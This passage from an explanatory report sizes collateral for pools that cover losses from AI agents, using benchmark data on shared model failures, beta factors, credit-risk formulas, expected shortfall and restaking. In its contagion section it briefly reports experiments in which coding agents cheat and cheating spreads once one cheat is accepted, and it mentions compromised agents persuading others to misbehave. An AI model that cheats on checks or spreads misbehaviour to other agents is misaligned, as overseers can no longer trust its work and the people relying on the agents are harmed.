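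*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) is the best source for newer models. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 models missed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%). Some of these misses may be grading errors, since the best model scored only 84% and Chen notes that the automatic grader can penalize long-winded answers.

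### Measurements on agents

The software that runs an agent's model, often called a scaffold or harness, strongly affects how well the agent works. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 134 public entries on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software problems. One Anthropic model solved from 168 to 317 of the problems, depending on which of nine scaffolds it ran in.

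The ten best agents all solved the same 285 problems and all failed the same 51. If ten agents with the same average success rate, 77%, failed independently, the expected number of problems that all ten failed would be far below one. Adding more agents reduced the number of shared failures, but *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) reports that 166 runs submitted up to September 2026 still left 27 problems unsolved.

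In *ProbeAgent*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for the same kind of mistake instead of the same failed task. They collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and harness and grouped them by cause, such as planning an action but never taking it. Among closely related combinations, which differed only in harness or model version, 4 of 9 pairs shared at least one kind of mistake. Among other pairs, 26 of 181 did. Nine pairs are too few for a reliable ratio, and the counts also depend on how finely the mistakes are grouped. A stricter setting cut the number of shared groups from 27 to 13.

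Agents can also fail together because they follow the same unclear instructions. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people independently wrote a program from one specification. This time coding agents wrote the programs. Ron and colleagues ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. They traced many of these joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Pool members who all have to apply the same badly drafted regulation could fail together in this way even if they shared no software.

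### Question difficulty and the baseline for independence

Whether models agree "too much" depends on how much independent models would agree. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that this baseline depends heavily on the analyst's choices. The usual baseline accounts for each model's accuracy but ignores that some questions are harder than others.

Suppose two agents each process the same 100 invoices. Ninety are routine, and neither agent gets them wrong. The other ten use a confusing layout, and each agent has a 50% chance of an error on each of these, independently of the other. Each agent then errs on 5% of the invoices, and both err on 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 2.5%. This is ten times the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% that would be expected if their errors were independent across all 100 invoices, and the correlation between their errors, ρ, is 0.47. Among the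 confusing invoices alone, the errors are uncorrelated.

When Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the baseline for the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank sharply and for some pairs turned slightly negative. But they had to infer difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question that most models miss counts as hard even if they miss it because of a shared blind spot.

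In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues found almost no correlation among OpenAI's models when they analyzed only those models, but the correlation returned as they added other companies' models for contrast. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. They advise evaluators to justify their choice of baseline, models and questions, repeat the analysis with other reasonable baselines, and investigate any differences.

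One way around the blind-spot problem is to measure difficulty without using the models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli used their disagreement as the measure of difficulty. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Voting as a panel, the models were 22 percentage points less accurate than independent judges would have been, and difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. (The "right" answer was whatever most people chose, so some of the errors may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.)

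A pool owes the same money whether its members failed through a common flaw or because they all met the same hard problem, so it doesn't have to settle this dispute. Suppose that in the pool of 1,000 agents, with a $100,000 loss per failure, each agent has a 0.5% chance of failing in 19 years out of 20, and in the twentieth year a new kind of fraud raises the chance to 10.5%. Within each year, the agents fail independently. The long-run average is still 1%, but a year with the new fraud brings about 105 failures and $10.5m in claims. The $2.1m that covered 99.9% of years under independence now runs out about once every 20 years.

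However, if confusing invoices reach different members at random times through the year, the difficulty averages out and has little effect on the pool. A benchmark can't show whether invoices arrive this way, because it gives every model the same questions.

### Wrong answers, failures and dollar losses

These studies measure different things, so a manager can't use one of their percentages directly as ρ. In Kim and colleagues' study, for example, two models chose the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both missed. Two models could match that rate even if they both erred on only one question in a million.

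*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates how often two agents err together from how often their wrong answers match. Suppose at least one of two agents errs on 100 invoices, both err on 40 of those, and on 24 of the 40 they pay the same wrong amount. The chance of a joint error, given at least one error, is 0.4, and the chance that the wrong answers match, given a joint error, is 0.6. Their product, 0.24, is the rate of *correlated wrong answers*. The relevant figure for a pool is 0.4, because the 16 invoices on which the agents made different mistakes can also lead to two claims each. Whether the mistakes match matters more when one agent checks another's work, since a checker that makes the same mistake will approve it.

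*Correlated failures*, which ρ measures, occur when two agents both cause a covered loss in the same period. To estimate ρ from test results, a manager also has to estimate how often members receive the same difficult input, how often someone catches the error, and whether the pool covers the damage. A travel agency's agent and a law firm's agent might not receive the same input all year, even if their models would make the same mistake on it.

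*Correlated dollar losses* can arise even when failures are independent, for example after a court ruling that raises the cost of every claim. But if 200 agents fail at once and each loses $500, the total is $100,000, no more than one agent's maximum loss in the running example.

A few very large losses can also distort an estimated correlation. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.83 between models' errors when they estimated unfamiliar quantities. The correlation fell to about 0.65 with methods that limit the influence of extreme items. Claims are likely to be just as uneven, so a manager should apply the pool's payout cap before calculating a correlation and then check how much the result changes without the largest event.

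### Why an average correlation can miss a rare event

Even with an accurate ρ, a manager can't tell how bad the worst years can be. In the pool with one hard year in 20, ρ is 0.048 and the 99.9% loss level is about $12.5m.

A second pool of 1,000 agents could have the same 1% average failure rate and the same ρ of 0.048, but a different pattern of failures. In almost every year, its members fail independently, each with a probability of 0.95%. About once in 2,000 years, a common shock makes all 1,000 fail, and the pool owes $100m. Because the shock is rarer than one year in 1,000, this pool's 99.9% loss level is only $2.1m, the same as under independence. Comparing agents two at a time would never distinguish the two pools, but expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of years does, since it is about $13m for the first pool and $50m for the second.

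Chen proves that, with three or more AI models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all of them fail together. In the mathematics test, a standard statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted that all 67 AI models would fail together on 2.3% of the problems, but they did so on 5.2%. That figure is based on only 17 problems, so its margin of error is wide (3.0% to 8.1%), but the prediction still falls outside it. A simpler statistical model that used only the average correlation was accurate for two AI models but grew less accurate as Chen added more, which suggests it would be unreliable for a pool with 1,000 members.

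Chen also describes the easy mistake of confusing two kinds of correlation. In the formula above, ρ is the correlation between yes-or-no outcomes, but many standard models of joint failure use the correlation between the hidden factors behind those outcomes, which is usually higher. An early version of Chen's analysis used the outcome correlation by mistake and predicted that all the AI models would fail on 0.16% of problems, while the correct version predicted 2.1%.

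### The beta factor

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have used a simpler measure of shared failure since the 1970s. The beta factor, written β, is the share of a component's failures that come from shared causes. If an agent has a 1% chance of failing in a year and β is 10%, shared causes account for 0.1 percentage points of that and the agent's own problems for the other 0.9.

The basic version assumes that a shared cause makes every component fail. Two such agents then both fail with a probability of about 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%) = 0.11%, roughly eleven times the probability for independent agents. In this version, β and ρ are nearly equal when failures are rare. In the second pool above, both are about 0.048.

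To estimate β from incident records, a manager lists every agent failure, groups those with the same root cause, and divides the number of failures that share a cause with at least one other by the total. Suppose a pool records 60 agent failures in three years. A bad update caused 11, a faulty exchange-rate feed caused 4, and the other 45 seem unrelated. The estimate of β is 15/60, or 25%. Without the bad update it would have been 4/49, or 8%, so one event triples the estimate.

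Failures with no known cause also make the estimate less certain. If ten of the 45 were never explained, the share of failures with a shared cause is 25% (15/60) when all ten are counted as isolated and 42% (25/60) when all ten are counted as shared. The manager should keep both figures. The manager also has to keep the records open long enough to include late claims, such as those from stolen logins.

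The basic beta factor suits a plant with two or three backup pumps, because one cause could well disable them all. It fits 1,000 agents less well, since most shared causes will hit only some of them. The manager should therefore also record how many agents each event exposed. If 220 agents had installed the bad update and 11 failed, the update disabled 5% of the agents exposed. If no shared event has happened yet, the estimate of β is zero, even if the members are highly vulnerable to one.

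### What a clean record can show

A pool that has never had a common shock can still put an upper limit on how often one occurs. If shocks arrive at a constant average rate of λ per year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T

If a pool has gone T years without a shock, the 95% upper bound on its yearly shock rate is about 3/T. The bound is one shock a year after three such years and 0.3 a year after ten. To show from experience alone that the yearly rate is below 0.1%, a pool would need about 3,000 years without a shock. If it had one shock in T years, the bound would rise to about 4.7/T.

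Adding members to the pool doesn't make it faster to estimate how often shared shocks occur. A thousand agents observed for three years provide 3,000 agent-years, enough for a reasonable estimate of how often a single agent fails, but only three years of evidence about a shock that would hit them all. For shocks that stay within one provider, a manager could combine the records of several providers. Five providers with three years each without a shock give 15 provider-years and an upper bound of 0.2 shocks a year for each provider, if they are about equally reliable and their shocks are independent.

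The calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant, but providers replace models within months, and attackers can choose when to attack. Even 3,000 years without a joint failure in older models would be weak evidence about the next one.

### Expert scenarios and shared tests

A manager can't estimate the rate from experience, so has to calculate it from quantities that people can judge or test. For example, a provider's update might make agents pay invoices twice. Experts might estimate that the provider makes such an error once in ten years and that its checks miss one such error in ten, which gives a yearly probability of 1%. The register shows that 40% of members use the model, and the experts think a quarter of those would cause a covered loss before the provider reversed the update. The scenario would therefore affect 10% of the pool, or 100 agents, and cost $10m.

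Experts should write down their estimates separately, with ranges and reasons, before they discuss them. Otherwise they may shift their estimates toward the first confident number they hear. Near misses can inform estimates for the early steps, for instance by showing how often bad updates got past a provider's checks. Asking several AI models to act as the experts would add less information than the number of models suggests. Kohli calculated that nine AI judges were equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes.

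A shared test suite can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The manager runs each member's agent in a copy of its working environment, where it can't do real damage, gives every agent the same corrupted price feed or malicious document, and counts how many fail. The test has to include the whole agent, with its scaffold, because scaffolds can change results as much as they did in Liu and colleagues' data.

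Multiple-choice questions are a poor substitute for realistic tasks. Chen gave the models 79 graduate science questions, both with and without answer options. The models all failed the same ten questions without the options, but there was no question they all failed with them.

The tests need checking, because a broken test can make every agent fail at once. When Huang and colleagues generated tests automatically, a reviewer rejected 638 candidates that had passed the automatic checks, most often because an agent could earn credit through a shortcut. A single failure may also be weak evidence about an agent. Huang and colleagues checked 119 explanations of failures by giving the same agent new tasks with the same suspected trigger, and in 48 cases the error never recurred.

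Testing partly solves the 3/T problem. If 3,000 independent test scenarios produce no joint failure, the 95% upper bound is 0.1% per scenario, and a pool could run that many in days. But someone still has to estimate how often members will meet such scenarios in a year. The bound is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate attacks, because an attacker will look for scenarios that the tests left out.

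### Carrying the uncertainty forward

The result should be a range for both the yearly probability of a shock and the share of members it hits. For the faulty-update scenario, the experts might settle on these three cases:

| Case | Weight | Yearly probability of the shock | Members that fail | Cost of the shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | $2m |
| Central | 50% | 1% | 10% | $10m |
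| High | 25% | 5% | 40% | $40m |

The experts give the high case one chance in four, and in that case a $40m shock has a yearly probability of 5%. The overall chance of a $40m year is therefore 0.25 × 5% = 1.25%. This is more than ten times the 0.1% threshold, so the pool's 99.9% loss level is above $40m. Using only the central case would put that level at roughly $12m, including ordinary claims.

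The collateral requirement depends on the weights as much as on the cases. If the experts gave the high case a weight of only 1%, a $40m year would have a probability of 0.05% and would no longer set the 99.9% loss level, although it would still raise the expected shortfall. No pool has enough loss history to show whether 1% or 25% is closer to the truth, so the manager should calculate the collateral with both and show members the difference.

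## Calculating the collateral for shared failures

A manager who has estimated how often shared failures happen and how many members they hit still has to convert those estimates into an amount of money. A short formula shows why adding members stops helping, but it isn't enough to size a pool, because losses in the worst years depend on more than the correlation.

### Why adding members stops helping

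Suppose a pool has n members whose yearly losses all have the same variance, σ², and any two members' losses have correlation ρ. (When every failure costs the same, as in the running example, this is the failure correlation.) The variance of the total loss is the sum of the n individual variances, plus a covariance of ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of members:

variance of total loss = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

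The average loss per member is the total divided by n, so its variance is this figure divided by n²:

variance of average loss = σ²/n + ρσ²(n − 1)/n = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

As members join, (1 − ρ)/n shrinks toward zero but ρ doesn't change, so the variance per member can't fall below ρσ², the correlation floor. Each member's luck has a private part and a common part. Pooling averages out the private part, because one member's bad year coincides with another's good one. The common part is the same for every member, so adding members doesn't reduce it.

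A pool of m independent members would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting that equal to the formula above and solving for m gives the number of independent members the pool is worth:

equivalent independent members = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A pool of 1,000 members is equivalent to about 500 independent members at ρ = 0.001, 91 at ρ = 0.01 and 20 at ρ = 0.05. The equivalent number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.05 even a million members are equivalent to only about 20 independent ones.

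A pool is less diversified when some members have more at stake than others. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* accounts for this by replacing 1/n with a concentration index, the sum of the squares of the members' shares of total exposure. If one member accounts for 10% of the exposure and 999 others split the rest equally, the index is about 0.011. Even if failures were independent, this 1,000-member pool would be only as diversified as one with roughly 90 equal members.

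### The running example with a common shock

In the running example, 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance per year of causing a $100,000 loss. Suppose there is also a 0.5% chance each year of a common shock, such as a faulty update to a model that most members use. In a shock year, each agent has a 60% chance of failing.

To see the effect of dependence alone, we keep each agent's total risk at 1%. The shock contributes 0.5% × 60% = 0.3 percentage points. The other 0.7 points must come from the 99.5% of years without a shock, so the background rate in those years is 0.7% / 0.995, or about 0.70%.

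The expected loss is still $1m. Shock years contribute 0.005 × 600 failures × $100,000 = $300,000, and the other years contribute 0.995 × 7.035 failures × $100,000 = $700,000.

The failure correlation comes from the chance that two given agents both fail:

P(both fail) = 0.005 × 0.6² + 0.995 × 0.007035² ≈ 0.00185

For independent agents it would be 0.01² = 0.0001. The difference is the covariance, and dividing it by the variance of a single agent's failure indicator gives ρ:

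ρ = (0.00185 − 0.0001) / 0.0099 ≈ 0.18

At the unrounded correlation of 0.177, the 1,000-member pool diversifies risk as well as 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.177) ≈ 5.6 independent members would. The standard deviation of its yearly loss is about $4.2m, compared with $315,000 if members failed independently.

The 99.9% loss level is the loss exceeded in only 0.1% of years. A year without a shock practically never has more than 30 failures, so the worst 0.1% of years are all shock years. Shocks occur in 0.5% of years, so losses exceed the level in one shock year in five. In a shock year, the number of failures has a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 15.5, so one shock year in five has more than about 600 + 0.84 × 15.5 ≈ 613 failures. The 99.9% loss level is therefore about $61m, compared with $2.1m for independent agents.

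The same calculation for other sizes of pool gives:

| Members | 99.9% level per member, independent | 99.9% level per member, with the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 10 | $20,000 | $70,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $64,000 |
| 1,000 | $2,100 | $61,300 |
| 10,000 | about $1,300 | $60,400 |

Pooling still saves members nearly 40% compared with full bonds, but almost all of the saving comes from the 40% of agents that survive the shock. Expanding the pool from 100 members to 10,000 barely increases the saving. If the manager had assumed independence and collected $2.1m, the pool would run short about once in 200 years instead of once in 1,000. In that year it would owe about $60m and could pay less than four cents on the dollar.

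The variance is a poor guide to the $61m. Assuming a bell curve and adding 3.09 standard deviations to the mean gives about $14m, which any shock would exhaust. The figure of 5.6 independent members is also a poor guide, because a pool of five or six independent agents would need only $20,000 to $33,000 per member.

A lower ρ does not always mean a smaller pool. If the yearly chance of the shock fell from 0.5% to 0.25%, ρ would halve to about 0.09, but the 99.9% level would still be about $60m. If the shock reached 30% of agents instead of 60%, the level would drop to about $31m. When a shock is more common than one year in 1,000, the collateral depends mostly on how many agents the shock reaches.

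### The one-factor credit formula

Banks have a similar problem, because a recession makes many borrowers default at once. The usual tool is a formula that Vasicek developed for loan portfolios, which international bank-capital rules also use. Van der Burgt (2026), in *Statistical Moments, Risk Weighting and Percentiles of a Loss Distribution*, sets it out. Applied to agents, it gives each one a hidden score:

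score = √r × f + √(1 − r) × ε

Here f is a factor that all agents share, such as how hard the year's tasks are, and ε is the agent's own luck. Both follow the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). An agent fails if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeler sets so that it fails with probability p. The latent correlation r is the correlation between two agents' hidden scores. Credit papers usually write it as ρ.

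In a very large pool the agents' own luck averages out, so the share that fails depends only on f. The share x that the pool exceeds with probability 1 − α is:

x = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) + √r × Φ⁻¹(α)) / √(1 − r)]

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a value of z. With p = 1% and α = 99.9%, Φ⁻¹(p) is −2.326 and Φ⁻¹(α) is 3.090. If r = 0.2, the numerator is −2.326 + 0.447 × 3.090 = −0.944. Dividing by √0.8 gives −1.056, and Φ(−1.056) is 14.6%. For 1,000 agents, this is about $14.6m.

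| Latent correlation r | Failure correlation ρ | Share failing at the 99.9% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004 | 4.7% |
| 0.2 | 0.024 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.12 | 42% |

Converting r into ρ requires the chance that both hidden scores fall below the threshold, which *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) calculates with the two-variable normal distribution. At low failure rates, ρ is much smaller than r because two scores can move together fairly closely without both falling in the worst 1%.

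Confusing the two, as Chen did in an early analysis, is expensive. Suppose a manager estimates from claims that ρ is 0.12 and enters that number in the formula as r. The formula returns about 9%, or $9m, when the correct answer is $42m.

The formula assumes an infinitely large pool, but this matters little here. Van der Burgt compared the formula with 500,000 simulations for portfolios of 2 to 2,000 borrowers and found that a correction for size mattered only below about 100 borrowers. The choice of r matters far more. For borrowers with a 1% default rate, the bank rules that van der Burgt uses set r at 0.193, which would put the 99.9% level for the running example at $14m. Regulators chose that value for loans, and there is no particular reason to expect it to suit AI agents.

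### The same correlation with different tails

In the credit formula, the shared factor varies smoothly, so there are mildly bad years, bad years and terrible ones. A common shock either happens or doesn't. To compare them fairly, we can choose r ≈ 0.60, which gives the credit model the same 1% failure rate and the same ρ of 0.18 as the common-shock example:

| Chance of a larger loss in a year | Smooth one-factor model | Common-shock model |
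|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $20m | $1.5m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $54m | $61m |
| 1 in 10,000 | $80m | $63m |

The models happen to give similar figures at one year in 1,000, but at one year in 100 their figures differ by a factor of 13. Ordinary years can help a manager choose between them. The common-shock model predicts about seven failures in a typical year. In the smooth model, failures are so concentrated in bad years that half of all years have about 0.1 expected failures or fewer. A pool that pays roughly seven claims every year therefore does not fit the smooth model with r = 0.60, even if it has never had a shock.

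At other values of ρ, the models can also give different results at the one-year-in-1,000 level. The two pools compared earlier both had ρ = 0.048. The 99.9% level was about $12.5m for the pool with one hard year in 20 and about $2.1m for the pool with a total failure about once in 2,000 years. A smooth one-factor model with the same failure rate and ρ gives about $23m.

*Model Risk in Credit Risk* (Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro, 2019) calculates how wide such disagreements can be. It considers every possible pattern of joint failure among interchangeable borrowers with a given failure rate and ρ, and proves that the highest and lowest values at risk occur in patterns where the number of failures takes at most three values. For 1,000 agents with a 1% failure rate and ρ = 0.048, the 99.9% level can range from about $1m to about $70m. The extreme patterns are contrived, and a manager who knows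 what the agents share can rule out many of them, but even exact measurements of the failure rate and ρ would not rule them out.

### Shocks near the 0.1% line

Because the 99.9% loss level ignores anything rarer than one year in 1,000, it jumps when a shock's probability crosses that line:

| Yearly chance of the shock | 99.9% loss level | Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | $2.3m | $54m |
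| 0.11% | $58m | $60m |
| 0.5% | $61m | $62m |

By the 3/T rule, every pool's record is too short to distinguish a shock with a yearly probability of 0.09% from one with a probability of 0.11%, but the difference changes the 99.9% level by a factor of 25. This gives the manager, or a member who wants a cheaper pool, a strong reason to argue for the lower estimate.

Expected shortfall moves much less, because it counts shocks whether their annual probability is just above or just below 0.1%. At 0.09%, nine-tenths of the worst 0.1% of years are shock years, costing about $60m each, and the rest are ordinary bad years costing about $2.4m. The average is $54m. Unlike the 99.9% level, expected shortfall reflects how large losses are once they exceed that level.

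*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure can matter by simulating a hypothetical fleet of customer-service agents that occasionally make large payments nobody can recover. Without safeguards, the 99% value at risk was about $17,000 per customer session, while the expected shortfall for the worst 1% was about $166,000. As human review and better ways to reverse mistakes were added, value at risk fell below the paper's $2,500 limit, so a manager looking only at that measure would have approved the fleet, but expected shortfall stayed above the limit throughout.

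Expected shortfall has its own weakness because it depends on the size of events nobody has seen. It doesn't exist if losses are so heavy-tailed that their average is infinite, and the variance formula can fail even with lighter tails. A firm cap on each payout prevents both problems in calculating what the pool owes.

### A model of many agents on one foundation model

Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve, but the monograph gives their own views and they call it preliminary. Most of it concerns what they call a fleet, a population of agents that share a foundation model and may affect one another. They write the loss from agent k as:

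loss from agent k = aₖ × M × B + ξₖ

B is 1 if a common shock happens and 0 if it doesn't, M is the size of the shock, and aₖ is how exposed the agent is, with an average of 1. The agent's own independent loss is ξₖ, with mean μ. As the fleet grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss, over the worst 1 − τ share of cases, approaches:

floor = M × P(shock) / (1 − τ) + μ

This holds if the shock's probability is no greater than 1 − τ. If it is greater, all of the worst cases contain a shock and the floor is M + μ. The number of agents doesn't appear in either formula.

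In the running example, the average member loses $60,000 in a shock year and about $700 otherwise, so M is about $59,300 and μ is about $700. For the worst 1% of years, the floor is 59,300 × 0.005 / 0.01 + 700, or about $30,000 per member. For the worst 0.1%, all of which are shock years, it is $60,000.

This result resembles the correlation floor but applies to expected shortfall, which is closer to what a pool needs. Nagaraj and Lee also simulated it. At the 99% level, a single agent needed $2,245 of protection. The amount per agent fell to $153 in a fleet of 256 independent agents, but only to $782 when all 256 shared a model.

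**Contagion.** In the monograph's model of contagion, each agent has links to c others on average, and a compromised agent passes the problem along each link with probability q. Then each compromised agent infects about β = cq others. If β is below 1, outbreaks die out after a few agents. If β is above 1, an outbreak can reach a large share S of the fleet, where S solves:

S = 1 − e^(−βS)

At β = 1.2, S is 31%, and at β = 2 it is 80%. In Vaid's experiments on cheating, about six agents saw each agent's code, so a cheat would cross the threshold if it had about a one-in-six chance of passing to each of them. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating by far more than that, so β would be well above 1 if the same effect held in the networks.

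To include contagion in the collateral, a manager can treat a large outbreak as another common shock. Suppose one agent in the pool becomes compromised about once in 100 years, and β is 1.2. The probability S that a randomly chosen first agent starts a large outbreak is then 31%, so the yearly chance of a large outbreak is 1% × 31% = 0.31%. It would hit about 310 of the 1,000 agents. Since 0.31% is above the 0.1% yearly chance that defines the 99.9% loss level, that level would be more than $31m.

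Splitting the fleet into m groups with no links between them limits an outbreak from one starting point to S/m of the fleet, but an attacker who gets into every group at once can still reach the full share S. The groups also have to be separated along every route by which a problem can spread. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which shared software passes a problem to 0.8 other agents on average, which is below the threshold of 1 for a large outbreak. If an agent can also persuade another 0.4 agents on average by sending them messages, the total is 1.2 and a large outbreak becomes possible. Adding these numbers assumes that an agent persuaded to misbehave can then spread the problem by both routes.

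**Attackers.** The chance of an accidental shock doesn't depend on how many people use a model, but the chance of an attack might. In the monograph, an attacker chooses between a shared model, where the damage grows with the number of agents using it, and a single smaller target. The shared model is harder to break into and attacking it brings more risk of retaliation, but it becomes the better target once enough agents depend on it. With the illustrative numbers, an attacker seeking profit switches to the shared model at about 36 agents, and one seeking disruption at about 5. If attackers also try harder as the prize grows, the floor rises with the size of the fleet.

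For a pool, the relevant number is the model's total number of users, not the pool's membership. A pool that grows from 1,000 to 2,000 members doesn't noticeably change the appeal of attacking a model with millions of users. But the manager should expect the risk to rise as the model becomes more popular, even if the pool stays the same. According to the monograph, past incidents may also be misleading, because most attackers want money and choose easier targets.

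All of these numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee didn't calibrate any of them to real agents. They say the chance of a common shock matters most and is the hardest to estimate. Their contagion result assumes randomly placed links, independent transmission and a very large fleet. The simulations closely reproduce the formulas, but they use the same assumptions, so they check the algebra and not whether real agents behave this way.

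### What can lower the floor

The monograph's main conclusion is that only prevention or cutting shared dependence can lower the floor for irreversible harm. Prevention means removing an agent's ability to do the damage, for example by taking away its permission to delete a production database. The part of the floor due to the shock is proportional to g(1 − c), where g is the share of agents exposed to the shock and c is the strength of prevention. Detection isn't in the formula because, by assumption, it acts only after the harm is done and can't undo it. The conclusion that detection can't lower the floor for irreversible harm therefore follows almost by definition.

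Much of the damage a pool pays for can be reversed. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment, and an operator can restore deleted files from a backup. A faulty update also takes time to cause damage. If monitoring stopped the update in the running example after 15% of agents had failed instead of 60%, the loss in a shock year would fall from $60m to $15m, and the floor would fall too. The monitoring would have to act much faster than CrowdStrike did in 2024.

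The monograph also argues that better detection can backfire because attackers switch to methods it can't catch. That is plausible, but the result assumes an attacker has a fixed amount of effort and never gives up. The result doesn't justify leaving accidental failures unmonitored.

A pool can also reduce the minimum collateral it needs by lowering its maximum payout. Halving that maximum halves what the pool owes in a shock year, but the victims lose just as much. Nagaraj and Lee would not count this as reducing the harm, and they argue that no amount of capital makes up for, say, leaked medical records. But the pool promises only money, so with enough collateral it can keep its promise even when the harm is permanent.

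Cutting shared dependence may not be enough. The monograph includes a case in which the agents share no model, prompt or tool but copy one another more when conditions are bad. The fleet's collateral still has a floor, because the agents all become more alike in the same bad years. In this example, the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of cases is 0.292, compared with an average loss of 0.173. Splitting the agents into 16 groups removes about four-fifths of that gap, but only if the groups don't face bad conditions at the same time.

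Nobody has tested whether AI agents copy one another more under stress. In an experiment that Nagaraj and Lee cite, unprompted language models followed the crowd less than finance professionals did, but some started following it when they were instructed to maximize profit.

The conclusion is therefore too strong for a pool if it means that monitoring is useless, and it may be too optimistic if it means that using different models is enough. It does hold for the remedy pools are most likely to try, recruiting more members who share the same dependency.

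### Choosing a model, a confidence level and a margin

A manager can put these pieces together as follows.

1. **List the shocks and choose a model for each.** Faulty updates, compromised packages and large outbreaks either happen or don't, so the common-shock model suits them. Conditions that vary by degree, such as the amount of fraud agents encounter, suit the one-factor model. Most pools will have both kinds.

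2. **Set the background rate last.** Subtract what the shocks contribute from each agent's total failure rate, as in the running example. Otherwise the calculation counts the same failures twice. If the model then predicts seven claims in an ordinary year and the pool actually gets 30, something is wrong with it.

3. **Simulate the pool.** For each simulated year, the program draws which shocks happen and how bad general conditions are, then which agents fail, and then applies the payout caps. A million simulated years leave about 1,000 beyond the 99.9% level, enough for a steady estimate of both that level and expected shortfall. The result is only as good as the probabilities that go in.

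4. **Choose the confidence level by what it leaves out.** The 99.9% standard comes from bank regulation, and a pool can choose another. But with a shock of 0.5% a year, a 99% standard requires only $1.5m, because it leaves the shock out entirely. Members should know that before they vote for the cheaper figure. If any large shock has a probability close to the chosen cutoff, the manager should use expected shortfall instead.

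5. **Add a margin by changing the inputs.** *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) warns that even modest errors in assumed dependence can materially change the capital a bank needs, and banks have far more data than agent pools do. Adding a flat 20% would not be enough. In the running example, if the shock might hit anywhere from 40% to 80% of agents, the 99.9% level runs from $41m to $81m. If its yearly probability might be anywhere from 0.05% to 2%, the level runs from $2.1m to about $63m.

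6. **Change the model as well as its inputs.** *Robust Bernoulli Mixture Models for Credit Portfolio Risk* (2024) calculates upper and lower bounds on portfolio risk when the latent correlation is uncertain. A simpler check is to rerun the simulation with a smooth factor in place of the largest shock, and then with the shock in place of the factor, keeping ρ the same. If the answers differ greatly, the pool should hold the larger amount unless the manager has a specific reason to reject the model behind it.

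If members can't afford the required collateral, they can lower the payout cap or exclude the largest shock from the pool's coverage. If they instead chose a lower ρ to make the figure look affordable, the pool would still promise the same payouts without enough collateral to cover them.

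## Checking that pledged collateral will be available when many agents fail

In the running example, a pool of 1,000 agents needs about $61m to survive a common shock. A pool with $61m in its accounts can still be unable to pay if someone else has a claim on the same assets or the shock has halved their price. Even sound assets are little help if they take a month to sell and victims need money this week.

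### Pledging the same capital more than once

Collateral reuse is easiest to study in restaking, where it is the business model. Restaking lets blockchain validators earn a second fee by pledging already-staked money to another service, such as a data store, which can then slash it too. *Financial Dynamics and Interconnected Risk of Liquid Restaking* (Sevim and Torres, 2026) puts the total in restaking services at over $28 billion in October 2025, although such totals can count one deposit more than once. The largest service, EigenLayer, held $19 billion. Its developer now markets slashing for AI agents under the name EigenCloud.

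*Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking*, by Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, gives the example of a pool with one unit of capital and commitments to three services. If the pool divides the capital equally, each service can claim up to a third of a unit, and together they can claim at most one unit. If the pool pledges the whole unit to each service, three simultaneous slashings create three units of claims against one unit of capital.

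When all commitments have the same risk, the variance of the claims is:

Var(L) = α²p(1 − p)G²[ρ + (1 − ρ)H]

L is the total of all slashing claims, before anyone decides which to pay. Each commitment is slashed with probability p and loses a share α when that happens. G is gross exposure, the sum of all commitments, so it is 1 when the pool divides its one unit of capital among them and 3 when it pledges the whole unit three times. H is the concentration index from the previous section, which equals 1/n for n equal commitments, and ρ is the failure correlation between any two commitments. The bracket is the earlier variance formula, and reusing capital affects the result through G².

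Adding commitments lowers H under both arrangements. If the pool divides its capital, G stays the same and the variance falls toward the correlation floor. If it pledges all its capital each time, G rises with every commitment. Here are the results for ρ = 0.05, as multiples of the figures for a single commitment:

| Commitments | Expected claims, capital divided | Standard deviation, capital divided | Expected claims, capital reused | Standard deviation, capital reused |
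|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.61 | 3 | 1.8 |
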